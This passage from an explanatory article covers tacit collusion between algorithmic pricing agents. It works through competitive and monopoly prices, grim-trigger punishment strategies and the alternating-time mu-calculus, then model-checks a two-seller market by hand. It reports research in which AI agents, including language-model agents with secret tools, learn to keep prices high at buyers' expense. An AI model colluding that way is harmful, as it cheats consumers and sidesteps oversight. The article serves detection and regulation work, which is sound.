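# The alternating-time mu-calculus and the detection of tacit collusion between AI agents

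## Tacit collusion, and what it would mean to specify it

Tacit collusion occurs when competing sellers keep prices above the competitive level without the communication or agreement that explicit collusion involves. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes it as informal cooperation in which firms watch and match each other's moves. Economists, starting with George Stigler and James Friedman in the 1960s and 1970s, developed the theory for human managers. Software now sets many prices, and a program that adjusts prices to increase profit may arrive at high ones without any meeting for an investigator to uncover.

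Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, imagines two firms that sell the same books online. Each manager, unaware of the other's plans, installs a program that tries out pricing rules and moves towards whichever earns most. Neither manager understands the program. Profits dip at first, then prices climb, and both firms earn more than before. Harrington postulated that this can happen. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, then produced it in simulation, using learning programs that never communicated and were not instructed to collude.

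What would a formal statement of such a pair's collusion contain, and what would an inspector need to check it? One candidate language for the statement is the alternating-time mu-calculus, a logic for stating what a named group of agents can force to happen whatever everyone else does. Whether it is suitable depends on what collusion is, and researchers disagree about that.

### Competitive and monopoly prices

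In a simple example, two sellers offer similar but not identical products and have no costs. Each day, they post their prices simultaneously. A seller who charges p while the rival charges r sells 12 − 2p + r units, so the day's profit is p(12 − 2p + r). For any given r, that profit is highest at p = (12 + r)/4.

If both sellers charge 4, each sells 8 units and earns 32, and neither gains by changing its price alone. That pair of prices is the one-period Nash equilibrium, which economists treat as the competitive outcome. A competitive price can be above cost because, as Harrington points out, a firm may have enough market power of its own to charge more than cost without any coordination.

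A single owner of both products would charge the joint monopoly price of 6 for each and earn 36 from each. Neither seller can reach this outcome alone, because a seller that charges 6 while its rival charges 4 earns only 24. Any price above 4 is supracompetitive.

Researchers usually report how far sellers have moved from competition towards monopoly with a collusion index:

Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

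The index, as given in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), is 0 at the one-period Nash equilibrium and 1 at joint monopoly. If the two sellers settle at a price of 5, each sells 7 units and earns 35, so Δ = (35 − 32)/(36 − 32) = 0.75. The price is only halfway from 4 to 6, but the index measures profit, which rises by 3 when the price goes from 4 to 5 and by only 1 when it goes from 5 to 6.

An average over sellers can also hide who gained. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) gives the example of individual scores of (0.1, 0.1), (0, 0.2) and (−0.1, 0.3). All three pairs average 0.1, although in the last pair one seller does worse than under competition. Computing Δ also requires the two benchmark profits. In a simulation, the experimenter can calculate them because they wrote the demand function. In a real market, someone has to estimate costs and demand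 first, and errors in those estimates affect the index.

### Strategies and runs

If the market opened for only one day, a price of 5 would not be stable, because the best reply to 5 is 4.25, which earns 36.125 instead of 35. Repetition changes the problem because tomorrow's price can depend on today's.

A strategy is a rule that tells a seller what to charge after every possible history of prices. A run is the sequence of prices that actually occurs. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, define a strategy (without randomness) as a series of functions from past actions to the next action, and note that one strategy for each player fixes exactly one run. The converse fails, and most of the difficulty in detecting tacit collusion comes from there. Compare two pairs of sellers:

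- The retaliating pair: each charges 5 as long as nobody has ever charged less than 5, and charges 4 for ever after somebody has.
- The rigid pair: each charges 5 every day, whatever happens.

Both pairs produce the run 5, 5, 5, ... forever and have the same Δ. They differ only in what would happen after a price cut, and no price cut occurs in this run.

For the retaliating pair, keeping the high price is in each seller's own interest if the seller gives enough weight to future profit. The discount factor δ is the weight a seller puts on a unit of profit tomorrow relative to one today. Undercutting once gains 1.125 today but costs 3 a day from tomorrow on (32 instead of 35), a discounted loss of 3δ/(1 − δ). The cut is unprofitable if 1.125 ≤ 3δ/(1 − δ), which holds once δ is at least about 0.27. To hold the full monopoly price of 6, δ has to be at least about 0.53, because the best cut gains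 4.5 and the punishment costs 4 a day.

Sivachandran and Paleja take the general version of this condition from the economist Dilip Abreu. The gain from deviating must not exceed the loss from the punishment that follows, and this must be true during the punishment as well as before it. Otherwise the threat is not credible, since the sellers would rather not carry it out. Here the threat is credible because 4 is the best reply to 4.

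The rigid pair's high price has no such support. Either seller could drop to 4.25 and earn an extra 1.125 every day without provoking any reaction, so keeping the price high is an ongoing mistake.

### Three definitions and the evidence they need

The simplest definition depends only on outcomes. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) defines a pair of strategies as collusive if both players earn more than at the one-period Nash equilibrium. An inspector needs only the profits and the competitive benchmark to apply this definition, and both pairs above meet it.

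Harrington defines collusion as firms' use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the supracompetitive outcome and punish it for departing. High prices alone don't meet this definition. Firms could, for example, lobby a government into setting a price floor above the competitive level, and prices would then be high without any collusive arrangement. Collusion requires a causal link between one firm's price today and its rivals' prices tomorrow. The retaliating pair therefore colludes in this sense, while the rigid pair does not.

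Calvano and colleagues explain why the difference matters. In an earlier simulation, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that learning programs restricted output, which raised prices, and they called this collusion. But the programs restricted output even more when they were short-sighted and had no memory of past actions. Such programs cannot punish anyone, so Calvano and colleagues suspect the programs failed to learn the best strategy. They add that firms would soon drop software that optimises so badly, so it would be a minor worry for competition authorities.

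That last step is open to doubt. A firm whose profits have risen has little reason to look for the even higher profit it is missing, and the buyers pay 5 either way. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) found no credible threats among its pretrained pairs of pricing policies, and suggests that realistic collusion may not rely on such threats. If that is right, a test for punishment would miss cases that matter to customers.

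To apply Harrington's definition, an inspector needs either the strategies themselves or a record of what happens after a price cut. A long run of 5s contains neither. Even a reaction to a cut does not prove collusion. Sivachandran and Paleja prove, for two players under some restrictions, that if punishment is strong enough to sustain collusion, a player's behavior after the other complies must differ by at least a minimum amount from its behavior after the other deviates. The converse does not hold. A seller who plays the best reply to the rival's price from the day before charges 4.25 after a 5 and 4 after a 4, so it also reacts to cuts, but two such sellers drift down to the competitive price.

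*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) finds no universal definition of collusion, but says the word generally refers to secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical definition that starts from the harm to those others and requires neither secrecy nor intention. According to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026), intention was left out to avoid assuming that artificial systems have any, and because the harm occurs with or without it.

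The definition compares a joint policy, which assigns a strategy to every agent, with a baseline joint policy. The policy is weakly collusive relative to the baseline if it makes each of two or more colluders better off and each of one or more victims worse off. It is strongly collusive if, in addition, both joint policies are Nash equilibria of the whole game.

If the baseline is "both always charge 4" and the buyers count as players, the retaliating pair and the rigid pair are both weakly collusive. When both sellers charge 5, each earns 35 instead of 32, while buyers pay more and get 14 units instead of 16. Only the retaliating pair can be strongly collusive, and only if δ is high enough. Checking for strong collusion therefore again requires knowing the strategies, because whether play is an equilibrium depends on what would follow a deviation. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion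 with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, test only the weak version in their experiments, on the grounds that language-model agents need not play equilibria.

The weak version depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If the sellers had been in a price war at 3, earning 27 each, an ordinary recovery to 4 would make both better off and the buyers worse off, so competition would count as weakly collusive relative to the price war. An inspector therefore needs everyone's payoffs under two joint policies, one of which is not being played, and an argument for why that one is the right baseline.

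Rose and colleagues object to using payoffs because a language model may have no coherent utility to compare. They would instead have an outside party, such as the platform operator, label actions as harmful. They also hold that agents who do not communicate are merely coordinating. But they count observing another agent's past actions as communication, so their definition still allows for tacit collusion, for example between two sellers who read each other's posted prices. Hammond and colleagues expect the line between explicit and tacit collusion to blur for AI agents, which can communicate in ways very different from human talk.

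Sivachandran and Paleja combine the requirements, calling a strategy profile collusive only if punishment sustains it in equilibrium and it leaves a third party worse off than one-period Nash play would. The harm requirement is sensible, since punishment can also sustain cooperation that harms nobody. It also means that the inspector needs evidence of both punishment and harm.

### Specifications and model checkers

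A specification states, in a language with exact rules of meaning, a property that a system should have or lack. To check one by computer, an analyst first builds a model, which is a finite list of the states the system can be in, with the moves that lead from each state to the next. A model checker is an algorithm that takes the model and the specification and computes the states in which the specification is true. It works on the whole model, so its answer covers every run the model allows, including runs that nobody has observed. If the real sellers follow rules that the analyst left out of the model, the answer may not hold for the real market.

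For the two sellers, a specification of retaliation might be "whenever seller 1 charges less than 5, seller 2 charges 4 the next day". The analyst restricts prices to a short list and has each state record the latest prices and whether anyone has ever gone below 5. If seller 1 is free to depart from its rule, the specification is true in a model built with the retaliating pair's rules and false in one built with the rigid pair's. The two pairs have identical price records, so those records could not have distinguished them.

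Now suppose that the analyst knows how the market works but not how the sellers decide. The model then contains every price each seller might choose, so the checker can establish only what the sellers are able to do. The statement "Together, the two sellers can keep both prices at 5 for ever" is true in this model, even on days when they are competing at 4. Naming the two as a group does not imply that they have an agreement, and their ability to keep prices high is no evidence that they are using it. A specification of tacit collusion therefore has to make clear whether it concerns what the agents could do, what their programs would do, or what anyone has seen them do.

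How much of this an inspector can settle depends on what they can access. If designers publish the full rules of a protocol, an analyst can put all of them into the model. Some learning programs store their strategy as a table that an analyst can read. A language model has no such table, but an experimenter can re-run it, force a price cut and watch the response. They can also look at its written reasoning and internal activations. In most real markets, including petrol stations, an outsider can see only the prices.

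## The alternating-time mu-calculus

The alternating-time mu-calculus (AMC) comes from the branch of computer science that checks hardware and communication protocols for errors. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced it alongside two less expressive logics, ATL and ATL*, for open systems, whose behavior depends partly on choices by an environment they do not control. Earlier temporal logics could express that something happens in every run of a system or in at least one. The three new logics can also express that some of a system's independent components can make it happen whatever the others do.

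"Alternating-time Temporal Logic" gives the example of a processor that needs to read from and write to shared memory. An older logic can express that there is always some run in which the processor eventually gets access, but that might be true only if all the other processors cooperate. ATL can express that the processor can get access even if none of them do. Similarly, saying that prices in a market might stay high is different from saying that two particular sellers can keep them high.

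### Game structures

An AMC formula is true or false in each state of a game structure, which has six parts:

- a number k of agents
- a finite set of states
- a finite set of propositions, which are basic statements such as "seller 1 charges 5"
- a labelling that lists the propositions true in each state
- for each agent a and state q, the number d_a(q) of moves that the agent has there, which is at least 1
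- a transition function, which gives the next state for every state and every combination of moves

All agents choose at once, and their combined choice determines a single next state. To model agents that take turns, the analyst gives every agent only one possible move when it isn't that agent's turn. The definition includes no probabilities or payoffs, so an analyst who cares about profit has to build it into the states, for example with the proposition "seller 1 earned at least 35 today".

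Jamroga and Penczek's *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* uses the example of two robots that push a carriage from opposite sides. The carriage has three positions, 0, 1 and 2, arranged in a circle, and each robot either pushes or waits. Suppose that when only robot 1 pushes, the carriage moves one place clockwise (0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 0), and when only robot 2 pushes, it moves one place counterclockwise. If both push or both wait, it stays where it is. This game structure has three states with four combinations of moves in each, so it has 12 transitions.

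### The formulas

Alur and colleagues build every formula from six kinds of expression. The meaning of each is the set of states in which it is true:

- p, a proposition: the states labelled with p.
- X, a variable: a set of states that the surrounding formula determines.
- ¬φ: the states in which φ is not true.
- φ ∨ ψ: the states in which φ or ψ or both are true.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○φ: the states in which the agents in coalition A have a joint move such that, whatever moves the other agents make, φ is true in the next state.
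- μX.φ: the smallest set S with the property that, when X stands for S, φ is true in exactly the states of S. This is the least fixed point.

"And" (∧) and "implies" are definable from ¬ and ∨ in the usual way. The formula νX.φ denotes the greatest fixed point, which is the largest set with the property just described. It is shorthand for ¬μX.¬φ′, where φ′ is φ with ¬X in place of X. Only the clause for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○ involves agents. The rest is the ordinary mu-calculus, which Dexter Kozen published in 1983.

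The carriage example illustrates the coalition operator. Suppose the carriage is at position 0. If robot 1 pushes, the carriage ends up at 1 if robot 2 waits, or at 0 if robot 2 pushes too. If robot 1 waits, the carriage ends up at 0 or 2. So ⟨⟨1⟩⟩○(not at 2) is true because robot 1 can push, and ⟨⟨1⟩⟩○(not at 1) is true because it can wait. But ⟨⟨1⟩⟩○(at 1) is false because neither move guarantees position 1. Together, the two robots can force any of the three positions.

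If the coalition A is empty, it has no moves to choose, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩○φ is true only if φ is true in every possible next state. If A contains all the agents, nobody else can interfere, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○φ is true as long as φ is true in at least one possible next state.

A coalition A can force φ only if it has a move that works whatever the other agents do. This is a stronger condition than "the others cannot prevent φ". Alur and colleagues describe two agents who each choose 1 or 2, where p is true afterwards only if the choices match. Agent 1 cannot force p, because agent 2 may choose the other number, but agent 2 cannot prevent p, because agent 1 may choose the same number. The two conditions coincide when agents take turns, but they can differ when agents move simultaneously, as sellers do when they post their prices at the same time.

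The clause requires only that a suitable joint move exists, not that the members of A have agreed to make it.

### From single steps to strategies

The AMC operator covers only the next state, although summaries often describe it as meaning that a coalition has a strategy for reaching some goal. Schewe and Finkbeiner's *Satisfiability and Finite Model Property for the Alternating-Time µ-Calculus* introduces it in these words but formally defines it for the next state only. The description fits ATL, where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ comes before a statement about a whole run, such as "p is always true". The combined formula is true in a state if the members of A have strategies that guarantee the statement in every run that can follow, whatever the other agents do. Each strategy may depend on the entire history so far.

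AMC has no quantifier over strategies. Its operator looks one joint move ahead, and long-run abilities come from applying it repeatedly inside a fixed point. Take "A can reach p", meaning that A can make p true sooner or later. This is true in a state if p is true there already, or if A can force a next state in which "A can reach p" is true. That description is circular, and a set X of states fits it if

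X = p ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○X.

Several sets may fit. If p is never true anywhere, the empty set fits, but so does the set of all states, because A can always force the next state to be some state or other. The right answer is the smallest set, which leaves out states that qualify only by pointing to one another. "A can keep p true forever" has a similar description with "and" in place of "or", and there the largest set is right, since nothing more has to happen as long as p never fails. In AMC:

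- A can reach p: μX.(p ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○X)
- A can keep p true forever: νX.(p ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○X)

To compute a least fixed point, a model checker starts with the empty set as X, works out where the formula after μX is true, takes the resulting set as the new X, and repeats until nothing changes. For "the two robots can bring the carriage to position 1", the successive sets are:

∅, {1}, {0, 1, 2}, {0, 1, 2}

Position 1 enters the set because the carriage is already there. Positions 0 and 2 enter because the robots can move the carriage to 1 in one step. For robot 1 alone, the sets are ∅, {1}, {1}, so it cannot bring the carriage to position 1 from anywhere else.

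The computation of a greatest fixed point starts with the set of all states and shrinks it. For "robot 1 can keep the carriage away from position 1 forever", the successive sets are {0, 1, 2}, {0, 2}, {0, 2}. Robot 1 can do this by waiting whenever the carriage is at 0 and pushing whenever it is at 2. However, robot 1 cannot force the carriage into position 1.

This last calculation also produced a strategy, although the formula contains none. Each state in the final set has a joint move that keeps the next state in the set, and following those moves keeps p true. For "A can reach p", the strategy in each state is to move into the set from an earlier round, so the number of steps left falls every time. Both strategies depend only on the current state. Jamroga and Penczek point out that a coalition that can achieve any ATL goal by remembering the history can also achieve it without memory.

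Memory matters in ATL*, where a formula can place several requirements on the same run. Suppose an agent is in a state where p is true, and can either stay or leave for a state where p is false. To make p true at the next step and false at the one after, it must stay once and then leave. A rule based only on the current state would give the same move both times. AMC expresses this requirement as ⟨⟨a⟩⟩○(p ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩○¬p), where each ⟨⟨a⟩⟩○ allows a separate choice of move.

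Repeating the calculation works only if a larger X never leads to a smaller result, so Alur and colleagues require every occurrence of X inside μX.φ to lie under an even number of negations. The formula μX.¬X violates this rule. The calculation starts with X as the empty set, which makes ¬X true in every state. X then becomes the set of all states, which makes ¬X true in none, so the calculation alternates between the two sets forever. No set equals its own complement, so there is no fixed point.

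Two negations cancel, and none of the other operators can turn a larger X into a smaller result. For example, if A can force the next state into some set, A can also force it into any set that contains the first. Under this rule, the sets in a least fixed-point calculation only grow, and those in a greatest fixed-point calculation only shrink. In a game structure with n states, the set can therefore change at most n times before the calculation stops.

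### Making something recur

Keeping p true forever is often more than an analyst needs. A specification might instead require that p keep coming back, however long the gaps between one occurrence and the next. "A can make p recur forever" is

νX.μY.((p ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○X) ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○Y).

The inner part, μY, is a version of "A can reach p". Because it is a least fixed point, A has to reach p in a finite number of steps. The p-state must also satisfy ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○X, which means that A can force the next state to be in X. The outer νX makes X the largest set of states from which all this is possible, so after each visit to p, A can reach p again.

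It might seem enough to require that A can always stay where p is within reach:

νX.(μY.(p ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○Y) ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○X)

This is weaker, as the example of a single agent with a single-use voucher shows. The states are "unspent", "spending" and "spent", and p is true only in "spending". In "unspent", the agent can keep the voucher or spend it. If it spends the voucher, it moves to "spending" and then to "spent", where it stays. By keeping the voucher forever, the agent always remains able to reach p, so the weaker formula is true in "unspent" even though p can happen at most once.

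The recurrence formula is correctly evaluated as false in all three states. When X contains all three, the inner calculation first adds "spending" to Y, then "unspent", from which the agent can get to "spending". X therefore shrinks to these two states, and the inner calculation starts again with Y empty. Now "spending" fails because the state after it, "spent", is no longer in X. No p-state qualifies any more, so Y stays empty and X becomes empty too.

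The inner calculation had to start again because its formula contains the outer variable X. Logicians call it alternation when a μ and a ν are nested and the inner one depends on the outer. The weaker formula also has a μ inside a ν, but it is alternation-free because its inner part does not contain X. A checker can therefore calculate that part once and reuse the result.

Small slips in these formulas can greatly change their meaning. To illustrate alternation, Alur and colleagues print νX.μY.((p ∧ X) ∨ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩○Y), which has plain X where the recurrence formula has ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○X. Without the ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○ operator, a p-state needs only its own membership in X to stay in X, so the formula is true exactly where agent a can reach p at least once.

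### How AMC relates to ATL and ATL*

ATL allows only three kinds of statement about runs after each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩: that something is true in the next state, that it is always true, or that one thing stays true until another becomes true. ATL* allows arbitrary combinations of these, such as the statement that an agent can ensure that either requests eventually stop or infinitely many grants occur. Alur and colleagues show that ATL cannot express this example.

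AMC is provably more expressive than ATL*. Every ATL* formula has an equivalent in AMC, but some AMC formulas have no equivalent in ATL*. One example is νX.(p ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○⟨⟨A⟩⟩○X), which is true if p is true now and A can make it true at every second step from then on, whether or not it is true at the steps between. An analyst could use this formula to describe an arrangement in which sellers keep prices high every other day. The alternation-free part of AMC is likewise more expressive than ATL, and ATL formulas translate directly into it. For instance, "A can keep φ true until ψ" becomes μX.(ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○X)).

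Translating ATL* takes more care. Alur and colleagues warn that if we take a mu-calculus formula for "some run satisfies this" and replace every "some next state" with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○, the result does not always mean that A can force such a run.

AMC is more expressive than ATL, but Jamroga and Penczek note that specifications are often much easier to read in the older temporal logics than in the mu-calculus. An analyst may therefore prefer to write a specification in ATL and translate it into AMC. AMC also cannot name a particular strategy and state several things about it, which some other logics can do.

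### The cost of checking

Alur and colleagues measure the size of a game structure by its number of transitions, m. The number of transitions from a state is the product of the numbers of moves available to each agent there, and m is the sum of these products over all states. Model checking a formula of length ℓ without alternation takes time O(m·ℓ).

For formulas with alternation, checking takes O((m·ℓ)^(d+1)) time, where d is the alternation depth, the length of the longest chain of alternating μ's and ν's. The recurrence formula has depth two, so its bound is proportional to the cube of m·ℓ. The exponent grows with d because each change in an outer variable can force the checker to repeat the inner calculations.

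A different method gives better bounds for deep formulas. *Efficient Model Checking for the Alternating-Time μ-Calculus via Effectivity Frames* (Hausmann, Humml and colleagues, 2025) describes how to turn the question "is φ true in state q?" into a game between two imaginary players, a verifier who tries to show φ is true and a refuter who tries to show it is false. At φ ∨ ψ the verifier picks which of the two to defend, and at φ ∧ ψ the refuter picks which to attack. At ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○φ the verifier chooses moves for the members of A, the refuter then chooses moves for everyone else, and play continues from the next state with φ. When play reaches a variable, it returns to the μ or ν that introduced that variable.

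Such a game can go on forever, so it needs a rule for who wins an infinite play. The rule gives each μ an odd number and each ν an even number, and never gives an outer fixed point a smaller number than one inside it. The verifier wins if the largest number that recurs infinitely often is even. In the recurrence formula, μY might be numbered 1 and νX 2. If play returns to X infinitely often, p keeps recurring, the largest recurring number is 2, and the verifier wins. If play eventually returns only to Y, A postpones p forever and the verifier loses.

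Computer scientists call these parity games. *Lasso Games* (2026) describes them as positionally determined, meaning that one player always has a winning strategy that depends only on the current position. Such a strategy is short, and a computer can verify it in polynomial time. It certifies that the formula is true if the verifier has it, or false if the refuter does. AMC model checking is therefore in NP ∩ coNP, the class of problems for which both "yes" and "no" answers have such certificates.

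Recent algorithms also solve parity games in quasi-polynomial time. Quasi-polynomial running times, such as n^(log n) for an input of size n, grow faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than exponential time.

ATL* model checking is far harder than AMC model checking, even though AMC can express more. Alur and colleagues show that it is complete for doubly exponential time, so the worst cases need time on the order of 2 to the power of an exponential. AMC can be both more expressive and easier to check because its bounds depend on the length of the AMC formula, and a short ATL* formula can need an enormous AMC equivalent. If a quick translation always existed, ATL* would be as easy to check as AMC. Writing a property in AMC can thus move much of the work from the checker to the person or program that produces the formula.

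Before model checking a formula, one can ask whether any game structure satisfies it at all. Schewe and Finkbeiner prove that this problem, called satisfiability, is EXPTIME-complete, which means that an algorithm can solve it in exponential time and that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. Every satisfiable formula has a finite model, and their method constructs one.

An analyst can use satisfiability to find out whether a specification demands the impossible. Suppose that h₁ and h₂ mean that sellers 1 and 2 charge high prices, and that a regulator wants each seller to be free to charge a high price but the pair to be unable to do so together:

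⟨⟨1⟩⟩○h₁ ∧ ⟨⟨2⟩⟩○h₂ ∧ ¬⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩○(h₁ ∧ h₂)

No game structure satisfies this. Seller 1 has a move that guarantees h₁ whatever seller 2 does, and seller 2 has a move that guarantees h₂ whatever seller 1 does. If they make those moves on the same day, both prices are high. A rule requiring collusion to be impossible in this sense would exclude every market in which sellers set their own prices.

### Why models grow so fast

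Model checking without alternation takes time proportional to m, the number of transitions, which can be very large. Jamroga and Penczek explain that with n states, k agents and at most d moves for each agent, m can reach n·d^k. If every seller can choose from five prices, two sellers have 25 combinations of moves in each state, and ten sellers have almost 10 million.

The number of states usually grows as well, because a state has to record something about every agent. If it records only each seller's latest price, k sellers with five possible prices each have 5^k states and 5^k combinations of moves in each state. That makes 25^k transitions, or 625 for two sellers, about 9.8 million for five and about 95 trillion for ten. Recording two days of prices instead of one squares the number of states. More generally, describing states by r yes-or-no features gives 2^r possible states. Jamroga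 and Penczek conclude that listing every transition is feasible only for the simplest models.

One of the two main ways tool builders reduce the problem is symbolic model checking, which stores whole sets of states as compact logical expressions, called binary decision diagrams, instead of listing states one by one. This works well if the system is regular enough for the expressions to stay short. MCMAS, an established checker for ATL, uses this method.

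### Effectivity frames and COOL-MC

Hausmann and colleagues instead reduce the number of moves that the checker has to examine. To evaluate ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○φ directly, a checker has to go through the coalition's joint moves and the other agents' replies to each. In a nested fixed point, it may do this many times in the same state. But different moves often lead to the same possible results. An effectivity frame leaves out the moves and records, for each state and coalition, only the sets of next states that the coalition can force. For robot 1 in position 0, these are {0, 1} and {0, 2}, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩○φ is true there exactly when φ is true throughout at least one of the two sets. Hausmann and colleagues prove that replacing the moves with these sets doesn't change the states in which a formula is true.

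They built this method into COOL-MC, which they believe to be the first model checker for the whole of AMC. COOL-MC can work on game structures directly or convert them into effectivity frames first. Conversion takes time, so the method saves time overall only if it speeds up the later checks enough. On random formulas and random models with 10 states and four agents, one version of the method became faster than direct checking at a formula size of about 16, while another did so only with much longer formulas.

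They also compared COOL-MC with MCMAS on two games, using formulas simple enough to write in ATL. In the castle game, each castle has a knight who either attacks another castle or stays home to defend. A knight who has attacked must rest for a turn, a castle whose knight is at home can block one attack, and each unblocked attack costs the castle a health point. The tools checked whether a knight can keep its own castle standing forever, and whether a coalition can destroy all the other castles without losing any of its own. MCMAS was consistently faster. Almost every joint move in this game has a different outcome, so effectivity frames saved little time, and less than the conversion took.

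In the modulo game, each agent picks a number, and the next state is the sum of these numbers and the previous state's number, modulo 10. Four agents choosing from 20 numbers each would have 160,000 combinations of moves in each state but only 10 possible next states. On this game, COOL-MC took roughly the same time however many numbers the agents could choose from, and it became faster than MCMAS as the numbers of moves and agents grew. But these timings exclude the conversion, which slowed sharply as the models grew. Hausmann and colleagues designed the game to show the benefit of their method, so it is a best case.

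The modulo game was also used to test a recurrence property, which states that a coalition can make the sums 0 and 5 both occur infinitely often. MCMAS cannot handle this property, so the comparison covered only versions of COOL-MC. The versions with effectivity frames again took roughly constant time, while those that worked directly on the game structure slowed down drastically as the number of moves rose.

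A market model whose states record every seller's latest price is closer to the castle game, because each combination of prices leads to a different state. If the states record only the lowest price, many combinations lead to the same state, and effectivity frames should help more. Such a model would be smaller, but it would not record which seller undercut the others.

### ATL*AS

Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025) present ATL*AS, a symbolic model checker that takes ATL* formulas directly. They describe it as the first available tool for full ATL* on infinite runs. COOL-MC could already check every ATL* property in principle, because AMC contains ATL*, but a user would first have to translate the formula into AMC. ATL*AS turns the part of the formula about runs into an automaton, which tracks whether a run meets the requirement. It then combines the automaton with the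 game structure and solves the resulting parity game.

As a test, they used processes that compete for a shared resource. The formula stated that each process can ensure that, whenever it is waiting, it eventually stops waiting. They compared ATL*AS with a version of MCMAS for a more expressive logic that includes ATL*:

| Processes | States | ATL*AS | MCMAS version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.94 s | 0.15 s |
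| 4 | 49 | 3.17 s | 234.25 s |
| 6 | 257 | 21.40 s | 60,851.20 s |

With six processes, ATL*AS finished in under half a minute, while the other tool needed almost 17 hours. But the largest of these models has only 257 states, fewer than the 625 needed to record the latest prices of four sellers who each choose from five prices.

Checking takes much less computation if every run ends after a known number of steps. For such finite runs, ATL*AS checked a simple counter model with more than 3 million states in under an hour and a half. The programs that build the automaton still failed on long formulas, running out of resources when Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli required agents to reach 19 goals one after another.

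They also applied the finite-run checker to a simulated cyberattack, in which two defenders share a budget and protect five servers from one attacker. ATL* assumes that all agents know the full state, but the defenders do not see everything the attacker does. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli therefore added rules that limit a defender's actions according to how suspicious a server looks. They checked the same formula with different budgets to find the smallest one with which the defenders can guarantee success. For the same attack, it was 10 under one rule for judging suspicion, 12 under another and 14 under the remaining two, so the result depended on how the analysts had modelled the defenders' behavior.

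## A two-price market worked by hand

In a very small market, a reader can follow every step of a model checker's calculation on paper. The market below is a constructed example, and so are the formulas applied to it. In each period, two sellers simultaneously choose a high price (H) or a low price (L). Their profits, with seller 1's first, are:

| | Seller 2 charges H | Seller 2 charges L |
|---|---|---|
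| Seller 1 charges H | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Seller 1 charges L | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single period, a seller earns more by charging L whatever its rival charges. It earns 5 instead of 3 if the rival charges H, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival charges L. Both sellers therefore charge L in the one-period Nash equilibrium, although both would earn more if both charged H. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Harrington discusses a market in which every profit is larger by 1, so a seller there gains or loses the same amounts by changing its price as it does here.

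The state of the market is the last pair of prices, with seller 1's first. In LH, for example, seller 1 has just undercut seller 2. Each seller can choose either price in each of the four states, which makes 16 transitions. The next state is the pair of prices the sellers choose, whatever the current state is.

### What the sellers can do

"The two sellers together can keep both prices high forever" is

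νX.(HH ∧ ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩○X)

where HH is a proposition that is true only in the state HH. The calculation starts with all four states and removes those that fail:

1. With X = {HH, HL, LH, LL}, the sellers can trivially force the next state to be in X. The only remaining requirement is that HH be true now, which leaves {HH}.
2. With X = {HH}, both sellers can charge H again and stay in X. Nothing changes, so the answer is {HH}.

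For seller 1 alone, the formula is νX.(HH ∧ ⟨⟨1⟩⟩○X). The first round again leaves {HH}. In the second round, seller 1 has no move that guarantees HH. If seller 1 charges H, seller 2 may charge L, and if seller 1 charges L, the next state cannot be HH. The result is therefore the empty set, and by symmetry the same holds for seller 2.

The two sellers together therefore have a power that neither has alone. The calculation did not use the profits or any information about how the sellers behave, so the result holds in every market with these states and moves. The formula is false in LL only because it requires HH to be true already. If we put ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩○ in front of it, it becomes true in LL too, since both sellers could switch to H in the next period.

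Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, argues that collusion requires both sellers to be complicit, and that a seller must always have a reasonable non-collusive option. The market is consistent with this, since high prices need both sellers and either one can prevent them by charging L in every period. But the same is true when the sellers are competing. An AMC formula evaluated on the open market, where both sellers are free to choose, describes what they can do rather than what they actually do.

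### Building in seller 2's program

Suppose seller 2 uses a program that sets its next price based on the last pair of prices. To study conduct, the analyst gives seller 2 only one move in each state, the move its program would make. Alur and colleagues do the same in an example with two processes, giving one process a single move in the states where its rules leave it no choice. Seller 1 keeps both its moves, so the model now has eight transitions.

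Here are four possible programs for seller 2:

| Program | After HH | After HL | After LH | After LL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always high | H | H | H | H |
| Always low | L | L | L | L |
| Grim trigger | H | L | L | L |
| Tit-for-tat | H | H | L | L |

Under grim trigger, seller 2 charges H only after HH. A single undercut makes seller 2 charge L forever, even though the strategy depends only on the previous period's prices, because each L that seller 2 charges prevents the next state from being HH. Under tit-for-tat, seller 2 copies seller 1's last price.

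Fixing seller 2's program also changes what seller 1 can do. On the open market, seller 1 cannot keep both prices high by itself. If seller 2 uses always high, grim trigger or tit-for-tat, seller 1 can keep both prices high from HH by continuing to charge H. It still cannot if seller 2 uses always low.

### A formula for reward and punishment

For seller 2, we can write Harrington's reward-and-punishment condition as

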